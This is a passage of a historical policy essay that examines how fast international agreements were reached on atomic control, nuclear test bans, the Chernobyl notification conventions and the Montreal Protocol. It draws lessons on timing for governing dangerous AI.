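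The commission then waited for its scientific committee, which found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. On 31 December 1946 the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten of the commission's twelve members had voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. Baruch resigned. The Council failed to agree, and by March 1947 it had sent the matter back to the commission.

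After that the commission issued reports but reached no agreement. The Soviet Union voted against the second report in September 1947, and the Security Council, busy with Palestine and Kashmir, never took it up. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission declared an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding. The talks continued until November 1949, more than two months after the Soviet test.

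### Who would disarm first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs gone before they accepted controls.

Any order of steps toward international control left one side exposed. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research and sat on Acheson's committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so handing over the American bombs in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if somebody double-crossed them. Lilienthal's consultants disliked writing such distrust into the plan and added a section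 on stages only because Acheson's committee insisted. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until others could not arm.

The Soviets also had reasons for suspicion. The American plan would have required them to admit foreign inspectors, who might discover weak points in Soviet defences, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Washington never defined that stage more precisely than as the point at which safeguards gave everyone security. It also tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific, less than a month after the negotiations opened. But the Soviet plan, under which the weapons would be destroyed before the two sides agreed on controls, would have required at least as much trust. Soviet negotiators conceded that nothing guaranteed the second agreement would follow the first.

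In the second year the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and put their nuclear fuel to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called only for destroying the weapons, although the Soviets agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed. The American delegate replied that the real issue was who would control the fuel, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

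Part of this conflict came from slowness. The authority would have needed years to become effective, and the side that moved first would have been at risk during that time. If everybody could have surrendered the bombs, opened the mines and admitted the inspectors on the same day, nobody would have had to go first. A quicker transition would have narrowed the dispute, though the Soviets would still have objected to inspectors on their territory.

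### Slowness or conflict of interest

The timeline offers little evidence that the institutions were simply too slow. The United States had a detailed proposal ready ten months after Hiroshima, and a majority of the commission backed it six and a half months later, 32 months before the Soviet test. The negotiators declared an impasse 15 months before the test, and nobody has shown what they would have done with more time.

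Wu concludes that an agreement required concessions beyond what states had traditionally been willing to make. Soviet documents support this conclusion. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, the plan would have failed even with a better timetable.

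Some historians think the negotiators missed chances to reach an agreement. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, notes that in 1947 the Soviets offered to let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans might have asked which cases those were, which could have moved the argument from the veto to the body's powers, a less sensitive subject. Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have accepted inspectors if the United States had recognized a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. Wu treats this as a hypothesis that nobody can prove or disprove. Such an agreement might also have done great harm to the countries in that sphere.

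Slowness might have defeated the plan even if Moscow had accepted it. If the Soviet Union had voted yes in December 1946, governments would have had 32 months before the first Soviet test to settle the charter, ratify it, recruit inspectors and find out where the world's uranium was. That deadline would have been irrelevant only if the Soviet Union had decided to stop its own bomb programme in the meantime, and the staging dispute was largely about whether anyone could rely on such promises.

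Delay also affected the two sides differently. Wu thinks the Soviets probably saw an advantage in it, and that progress on their own bomb may have stiffened their position. In the simple model of a process, a late step keeps its value if it comes before the deadline. But as these negotiations went on, the Soviet Union, whose participation was essential, had less reason to take part.

### The proposals for force

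The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known civilian to propose using the monopoly as a threat. He wanted the West to form an alliance so powerful that it could invite the Soviet Union to join on condition that it accepted international control, and go to war if it refused. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that this was a conditional threat meant to prevent a war, and that Russell added to the controversy by later misdescribing what he had said. Less forgiving critics note that he was already discussing such a war in the autumn of 1945, months before there was a Baruch Plan for Moscow to reject. An ultimatum that requires a great power to surrender part of its sovereignty may also differ little from a decision to fight.

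Russell's threat also had to come before the Soviet Union acquired a store of bombs. In a speech in Amsterdam in October 1947, reported by the news agency NZPA, he described a war fought after that point. Soviet troops would occupy the western part of the Continent, he said, America would bomb it, and little of western Europe would survive except as a site for military outposts.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that preventive war had wide support in the armed forces, though officers were often cryptic about it. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for it in a classified memorandum. In December 1947, a board that had studied the Bikini tests wrote that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider such a change, bracketed the relevant paragraphs, and sent the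 document to the White House.

However, the board was mainly concerned with an enemy that was about to attack, and such an enemy would already have built the bomb. Russell's threat comes closer to a pivotal act, because its purpose was to prevent the Soviet Union from ever having atomic weapons. Some of the bluntest public calls for war came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, recommended preventive war in an interview the same year and lost his post for it.

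Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. In his memoirs he called it foolish to think that war could stop war, and wrote that the nation did not believe in aggression. Gentile accepts that preventive war conflicted with an American ideal of never striking first, but warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. The historian Russell Weigley argued that deterrence became American policy soon after Hiroshima. Gentile replies that the war plans were designed to win by quickly destroying Soviet industry from the air. In his view, preventive war fitted the military thinking of the time fairly well, and the obstacle was mainly political.

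### Bombs, bombers and the wrong date

The size of the US atomic stockpile, which was hidden from the public, was also a practical obstacle. The US Department of Energy (1993) later declassified it. The table lists the stockpile totals beside the intelligence estimates that Steury (2005) collected from the files in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Year | US bombs at the end of the year | American estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
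|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | None yet |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 1949 | 170 | The same, in a report issued five days before the test |

Some reference works give higher totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949. On either count, the United States had few bombs while the Baruch Plan was under serious discussion.

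*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined for the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would achieve. By Gentile's account, Harmon, Rice and colleagues expected it to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and thought it might even unite people behind their government. At the end of 1948, a few months before they finished, the United States had fewer bombs than target cities. Military studies also assumed that the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe, so an attack would have exposed America's allies to invasion while leaving most Soviet industry standing.

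The bombers' limited range was a further constraint. The first plan for war with the Soviet Union, in 1946, put them at bases in Britain, Egypt and India, and its successor also relied on advanced bases. Even a war that the United States started alone would have needed access to other countries' territory. The distances were so long that in 1947 a contributor to an air force journal proposed one-way missions. To stop the Soviet bomb programme, the crews would also have had to find its plants, which lay deep inside the country under the control of the interior ministry. American analysts had no direct evidence of the uranium deposits the programme was using in the Urals.

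A decisive attack would therefore have needed several years of preparation, and the estimates suggested there was enough time. A planner who expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953 could have waited until the end of 1950, when the US stockpile reached 299 bombs, and believed there was time to spare. By then, 16 months would have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

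In July 1948 analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably need another five years to build a bomb, but it needed 14 months. Even their earliest date was about ten months too late. The estimates had got worse with further study. The first, in October 1946, came with a warning that it was educated guesswork, yet the near end of its range was only a few months off. The British expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Groves had expected the Soviets to take twenty years, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. Bush and the chemist James Conant came much closer. *The Manhattan Project*, another history of the programme, records their view that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years.

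Steury traces the mistake mainly to uranium. The United States and Britain controlled the best foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment, and the Soviet Union often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Analysts trusted prewar geological surveys and concluded that a shortage of ore would hold the programme back. Yet by early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were large enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw the figures but concluded that the Soviets could not have a programme that large because they lacked the ore.

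In the summer of 1948, US intelligence analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that, in response, they predicted more Soviet bombs but did not move up the expected date of the first one.

The mistaken estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb hurt the effort at international control as well as any possible use of preventive force. Wu thinks it encouraged American officials to believe they could get international control on their own terms and could safely hold firm on points such as the veto. A shorter estimate might have made them more flexible, though it might also have strengthened the case for force.

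The deadline passed on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, but the US government did not notice at the time. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* explains that only an interim network for detecting foreign tests was in routine operation that year. Truman first learned of unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific on 9 September, 11 days after the explosion.

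### What partial progress was worth

By August 1949 the process had produced three reports, a majority in the United Nations and a good deal of technical work on where safeguards should apply. It had put no mines under international ownership and sent out no inspectors, so it offered practically no protection against a Soviet bomb. Up to that point it was a threshold process that could not work without Soviet agreement.

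International control might later have brought benefits stage by stage. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, control of raw materials came first, and an authority that tracked the world's uranium could have slowed or exposed a secret programme long before the other stages were complete. The mistake over Soviet ore shows how valuable such a survey would have been. But none of this could begin inside the Soviet Union until Moscow agreed, and the American plan put the early and later stages in a single treaty. In 1946 the Joint Chiefs doubted that anyone yet had a realistic system of inspection. In a memorandum in the State Department's published records, they still urged continued efforts to find one, since the alternative was an arms race.

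A narrower measure, the American and British effort to control high-grade uranium, had some effect without Soviet consent. It began before the war ended and took effect source by source. Steury agrees that the lack of good ore handicapped the Soviet programme, although nobody knows how many months of delay it caused. The effort also helped convince analysts that they had more time than they did.

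Later negotiators could still use the technical studies, but international inspection took much longer to establish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, was founded in 1957 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

The comparison with AI has limits, and they do not all favour the same side. The Soviet test ended the monopoly but did not cause a catastrophe. Baruch presumed that nobody would start a war with only one bomb. After missing this deadline, governments could still try to limit the number and spread of weapons, whereas Yudkowsky expects no second chance after somebody builds an unaligned AGI. On the other hand, the American monopoly lasted four years, at least twice as long as the gap he expects between the first AGI and the next, and the Americans still had few bombs for most of it. An AGI that could design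 its own weapons might not need as long to build up.

This case also complicates Critch's hope that early demonstrations will bring outsiders into a process. Few demonstrations could be more convincing than Hiroshima, and it led governments to negotiate within months. But the Soviet government could also respond to the same evidence by building its own bomb, and Stalin decided in 1945 to do so.

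## Two nuclear agreements reached within months

Governments can agree much faster than they did over atomic energy in the 1940s. In July 1963, after eight years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days of talks in Moscow, and it entered into force less than three months after those talks opened. In 1986, a treaty on nuclear accidents entered into force six months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Both agreements followed a frightening event and left out the hardest questions.

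### The long approach to the test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was almost twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Negotiations began in May 1955, when the Soviet Union included a test ban in a broad disarmament plan, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Later that year Moscow proposed a separate ban, but for three years the Western powers insisted on progress in other arms control first.

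The most persistent obstacle was inspection. Soviet leaders argued that nobody could hide a nuclear test, so a promise was enough. President Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were sure to be noticed. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They expected it to detect 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more, as Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The three nuclear powers began formal talks in Geneva that October and, after a last round of explosions, stopped testing for almost three years.

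This moratorium took months to arrange and protected people from fallout while it lasted, but it rested only on public statements, so any of the three countries could end it at will. The Soviet Union did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers, by then including France, carried out a record 178 tests.

A mistake delayed the Geneva talks. American analysts studied a series of underground tests from late 1958 and concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, so more inspections would be needed. But the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

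Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly agreed on a ban that exempted only small underground tests. They left two questions for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the opportunity to reach an agreement disappeared.

By early 1963 much of the dispute was over how many inspections a year would be allowed on Soviet territory. The Americans had once wanted 20 and had come down to seven. Kennedy would have considered five or six, while the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The two sides also disagreed about who would inspect and how large an area they could search. Khrushchev had a more basic objection as well, writing in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

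### The missile crisis and the ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reduce tension, but it did not immediately produce an agreement. In December Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, but the two governments kept haggling over the number. Until late spring 1963 he continued to reject a ban that left out underground tests. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired, and on 2 July, more than eight months after the crisis, Khrushchev proposed a limited ban.

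Khrushchev probably had other reasons besides the crisis. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. Soviet leaders also feared a West German bomb.

The talks opened on 15 July, and at the first meeting Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, describe another sign that a full ban was no longer possible. When the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have been needed to discuss underground tests, nobody answered. The negotiators turned to the limited ban and initialled a text on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

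The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions without entering the other's territory, so leaving out underground tests removed the argument over inspectors. The ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories, attributes the short negotiation to the nearly ten years of deliberation before it. *Time* magazine, counting from the Baruch Plan, put that period at more than 17 years.

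The West had first offered a limited ban in April 1959, and it did so again in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time, so the two sides took more than four years to accept a bargain available from the start. The moratorium covered over half of that period. Most of the harm from the delay came from the explosions of 1961 and 1962, many of them in the atmosphere.

### What the partial ban achieved

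Between 1953 and 1958 the three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The three powers stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1963. France and China never signed the treaty, and between them they conducted more than 70 further atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Those tests reduced the treaty's benefit, but it was still a successful step in a cumulative process, because every test avoided meant less fallout.

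The treaty did much less to limit the weapons themselves. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it in return for a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty eased the superpowers' arms development by making underground testing routine.

Kennedy had also hoped to keep other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. His officials considered military action against the Chinese programme, and he told Harriman to sound out the Soviets about acting together, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, 14 months after the signing, so once again neither an agreement nor force had stopped a determined government.

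Kimball and Boese also argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. This is difficult to prove, since the dispute over inspections might have blocked a full ban for years anyway. But the simple model of a cumulative process omits the possibility that an early success can delay the next step by satisfying the people who were demanding both.

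### The full ban, still not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came thirty-three years after the partial ban. In 1988 six countries tried to ban underground tests sooner by proposing an amendment to the old treaty. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and at a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block one.

Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began work on a separate treaty in 1994. The conference required consensus, and the talks ended in August 1996 without it. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, as the physicians' group IPPNW recounts in *30 years later* (2026).

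They could not get round the rule on entry into force in the same way, because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), from the CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the ban. The Arms Control Association lists the nine as China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer.

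Delay is likely in any coalition where every member is essential, even when all the governments are willing. If each of the 44 had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying by a given date, the chance that all of them would do so is about one in ten.

The comprehensive ban is a threshold process that has not reached its legal threshold, but it has achieved a good deal in practice. Its monitoring network has 307 of 337 planned facilities running. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Governments have other reasons not to test, so the treaty doesn't account for all of this restraint.

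The restraint is also easier to abandon than a treaty in force would be. In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered new tests. His energy secretary quickly denied any such plans, and no American test had followed by September 2026. In August 2026, Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported a warning from the UN's disarmament chief that one country's return to testing could set off tests by others.

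### Six months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Experts met in Vienna that summer to draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention in February 1987.

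The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Governments could turn much of that material into binding duties.

Those duties were also modest. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to promptly tell the agency in Vienna and any countries an accident may affect what happened, when and where. The state must then pass on information that helps them limit the harm. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A government that accepts these terms gives up only the option of hiding an accident, which fallout crossing the border would probably reveal anyway. In exchange, it gets a warning when a neighbour has an accident. It does not have to close a reactor, change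 its design or admit an inspector.

The rule on entry into force was equally undemanding. It required the consent of only three states, so the convention could take effect 31 days after adoption, and that date is weak evidence of how many countries had accepted it. A duty to warn is still useful without universal membership, because each new member adds warnings about its own reactors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, counts 136 parties, including four international organisations.

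The shock of the accident quickly led governments to agree on how to respond to the next one, but neither convention made another explosion less likely. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, and it entered into force in 1996, ten years after the accident.

### How long agreements usually take

It is unusual to reach a substantive agreement within six months. The table compares the two nuclear cases with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, two major arms treaties and American trade agreements. The arms treaties are SALT I, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, and START I, which reduced them. The trade figures come from a study of 20 agreements that Hutt describes in *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take*.

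| Agreement and start of the count | Until signature or adoption | From then until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, from May 1955 | 8 years 3 months | 2 months |
| The same treaty, from the opening of the Moscow talks | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| Accident notification, from the Chernobyl explosion | 5 months | 1 month |
| Hotline, from the US proposal of December 1962 | 6 months | At once |
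| SALT I, from November 1969 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| START I, from May 1982 | 9 years 2 months | 3 years 4 months |
| US trade agreements, average | 1 year 6 months | About 2 years |

How quickly an agreement was reached depends on where the count starts. Outlook India's *Slow Vs Quick* gives the first hotline 12 months instead of six, presumably because both sides had included better communications in their disarmament plans by the summer of 1962. An agreement can also take effect long before it changes anything in practice. *Hot Line Agreements*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the two governments agreed to add satellite links in September 1971, but the links did not work until January 1978.

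An agreement needs preparation, political will, bargaining and ratification, and any of these can be the slow part. The Office of the Historian's *SALT I, 1969–1972* documents how the American government spent nine months of 1969 preparing for SALT I, including a study of whether it could monitor Soviet forces. The bargaining then took two and a half years. Preparation for the test ban was mostly finished by 1960, but the negotiators then had to wait for leaders who wanted an agreement enough to make concessions.

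START I was slow at almost every stage. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and they resumed only in 1985. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing. Governments then had to settle which successor states would count as nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*. The reductions were not due until December 2001, more than 19 years after the first talks.

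How long a trade agreement takes depends heavily on the partner and the topics it covers. The United States and Jordan reached agreement in four months and had their deal in effect within a year and a half. The US agreement with Panama took eight and a half years, most of them after negotiators had reached agreement. Having a monarchy as a partner cut negotiating time by about half, which suggests that domestic politics causes much of the delay. The study *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* points to another cause, which is that rules reaching into national policy are more sensitive than tariffs.

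Leaders can try to speed up negotiations by setting a deadline. In April 2025 Trump gave dozens of countries ninety days to negotiate before high tariffs returned. By early July he had one signed agreement, with Britain, and a preliminary one with Vietnam, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025). The British text was five pages long and mostly a framework for later talks, so the parties saved time by leaving things out, as negotiators had with the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions.

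### Whether the shock comes early enough

A shock mainly shortens the wait for political will. It may also shorten the bargaining, because frightened governments will accept a smaller agreement they had refused. It cannot replace years of technical work, and some shocks set agreements back. The loss of the U-2 derailed a test ban that was nearly ready, and the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed START I after both sides had signed it.

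The shocks in these cases also left people able to respond. Bikini and Chernobyl greatly harmed some people, and the missile crisis ended without a nuclear war. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure of an AGI to kill everyone, which would leave no one to negotiate a treaty. To help, a shock would have to be a smaller accident or a convincing demonstration, of the kind Critch hoped for, and come early enough before the deadline.

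If such a warning came only with the first AGI, a treaty would have to fit into the same short gap as Yudkowsky's act. The earlier calculation gives an agreement as quick as the Chernobyl convention an 86 per cent chance of being in time. An agreement that took a year, as the test ban did from the missile crisis to entry into force, would have a 57 per cent chance, and one as slow as SALT I would certainly be late.

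Even the 57 per cent is generous for a ban on dangerous AI. A year was enough after the missile crisis because diplomats already knew each other's positions and could drop the ban on underground tests, which needed inspectors. Training an AI model is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, since it happens inside buildings and leaves no fallout for a neighbour to detect. Wasil and colleagues think any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. If so, governments could not save time by leaving it out, and their experts would have to work out the methods before the shock.

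A warning several years before the deadline, which Kulveit and Christiano think more likely, would give slower institutions a chance to act. Governments could then follow a quick agreement on reporting accidents with a harder one on preventing them. After Chernobyl, governments took eight years to adopt the one on prevention, and they had no comparable deadline.

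## How the Montreal Protocol was strengthened in stages

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best evidence that an international process can protect people in stages. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy ozone. The original treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and by 1996 those countries had almost entirely stopped using them.

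### From the first warning to the treaty

In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all of the two main CFCs produced until then were still in the air. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that they thought the gases were harmless. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light would break the gases apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production fell for several years, then rose again as other uses grew.

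By 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences expected that continued CFC production at 1977 levels would eventually remove 5 to 7 per cent of the world's ozone, and the public lost interest. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and allowed them to negotiate limits later, but did not require anyone to cut production.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling drastically every spring. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) points out that nobody had predicted this ozone hole and that the threat proved far worse than forecast. Estimates of the first Soviet bomb had also been too optimistic. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months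 after the ozone hole paper, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

Getting from Molina and Rowland's paper to a binding limit took about fifteen years. It would have taken longer if governments had waited for each step to finish before starting the next. The Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had agreed on the Protocol that built on it.

### Rules that made it easy to tighten

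The negotiators of 1987 settled for modest cuts but made them easy to deepen. Members can use an *adjustment* to change the size or date of a cut for a chemical already on the treaty's list. They adopt adjustments by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Since the early 1990s, that vote has had to include majorities of both the developing and the industrialised members. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after the official notice, even a member that opposed it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

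Governments agreed both an adjustment and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect after eight months. The amendment, which added other chemicals such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride, took 25 months. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996. That adjustment took effect after ten months, and the accompanying amendment after nearly 19.

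The simple model of lateness can be applied to the 17 months saved in London. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in ten years, taking a 20-point step 17 months earlier adds about 3 points. If the deadline must fall between years 2 and 5, and the 17 months lie within that period, the same change adds more than 9 points.

Governments also have to reconsider the limits at set intervals, and since 1990 they have done so at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. Earlier reports of this kind provided the basis for negotiating the Vienna and Montreal treaties, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which coordinated them with the UN Environment Programme. The calendar for the 2026 assessment, published by the US agency NOAA, lists dates for each draft, outside review and a final meeting in Geneva in July. Because the reviews are scheduled,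 nobody has to persuade reluctant governments to reopen the subject each time the science changes.

Other rules dealt with countries that might not join. The Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, from countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 use of the controlled chemicals. No small country could therefore block it, whereas any one of 44 states can block the comprehensive test ban treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exporting to them from 1993. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade limits central to the Protocol's success, because a country loses more trade by staying out as more of its trading partners join.

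Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In London the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, although $335 million of that was left over from earlier years.

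The ten-year grace period was a deliberate delay, acceptable because damage to the ozone layer is cumulative and the countries given the extra time accounted for a small share of it. Grace periods are common in regulation, and the EU AI Act also has phased dates. But a worldwide ban on dangerous AI could not include one like this, because a country allowed to build the forbidden system for ten more years could cause the catastrophe by itself.

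### What each stage bought

The limits give a rough measure of each stage. The last column of the table shows how much CFC an industrialised country could have used between 1990 and 2019, measured in years of use at its 1986 level. The first row assumes that use would have grown by 3 per cent a year without a treaty. The figures leave out other chemicals, small exemptions and developing countries.

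| Version of the treaty | Agreed | CFC limits in force | Final limit on CFCs | Use allowed, 1990–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | – | None | 54 years' worth |
| Original Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | 18 |
| London | June 1990 | March 1991 | Zero from 2000 | About 6 |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | September 1993 | Zero from 1996 | 4 to 5 |

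By this count the original Protocol did nearly three quarters of the work. Yet it would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because CFCs stay in the air so long. If *C* is the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount emitted each year and *τ* the average lifetime of a molecule, the amount in the air changes each year by

*E* − *C*/*τ*

In the late 1980s, yearly emissions of CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, equalled roughly 5 per cent of the amount already in the air. Its lifetime is about a century, so natural processes removed only about 1 per cent a year, and the total grew by about 4 per cent. Halving emissions would have slowed the growth to 1.5 per cent. Countries had to cut emissions by about 80 per cent to stop the growth, but the original Protocol did not require any country to cut that much.

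NOAA has charted the predicted abundance of ozone-depleting chemicals and the extra cases of skin cancer under successive versions of the treaty up to 2100. Projections of this kind showed a lasting decline only with the Copenhagen changes. In "Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence" (1996), Harry Slaper and colleagues projected skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe. Without any limits, skin cancer would have become about four times as common by 2100, and under the 1987 text about twice as common. Under the Copenhagen rules, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060.

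The original Protocol therefore cut the extra cancers expected by 2100 by about two thirds, and the later changes removed most of the rest. This strongly supports Critch's view that a process can work piecemeal. If negotiators had held out for a complete phase-out in 1987, they might have had no treaty for several more years. But the first step was worth taking partly because the later ones followed. If governments had stopped at the 1987 text, the extra cancers would have kept increasing after 2100.

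### Simulations of a world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists have studied the treaty's effect with "world avoided" simulations, which model the atmosphere as if governments had never limited ozone-depleting chemicals. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, and let production of these chemicals grow by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, sunburning ultraviolet light in summer had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

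Some of the losses in this simulation came suddenly. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Changes in the air's circulation had cooled the region enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole to start there too. Anyone monitoring only tropical ozone would have seen no warning, and by the time the collapse began it would have been too late to prevent, because the CFCs already in the air would have lasted for decades.

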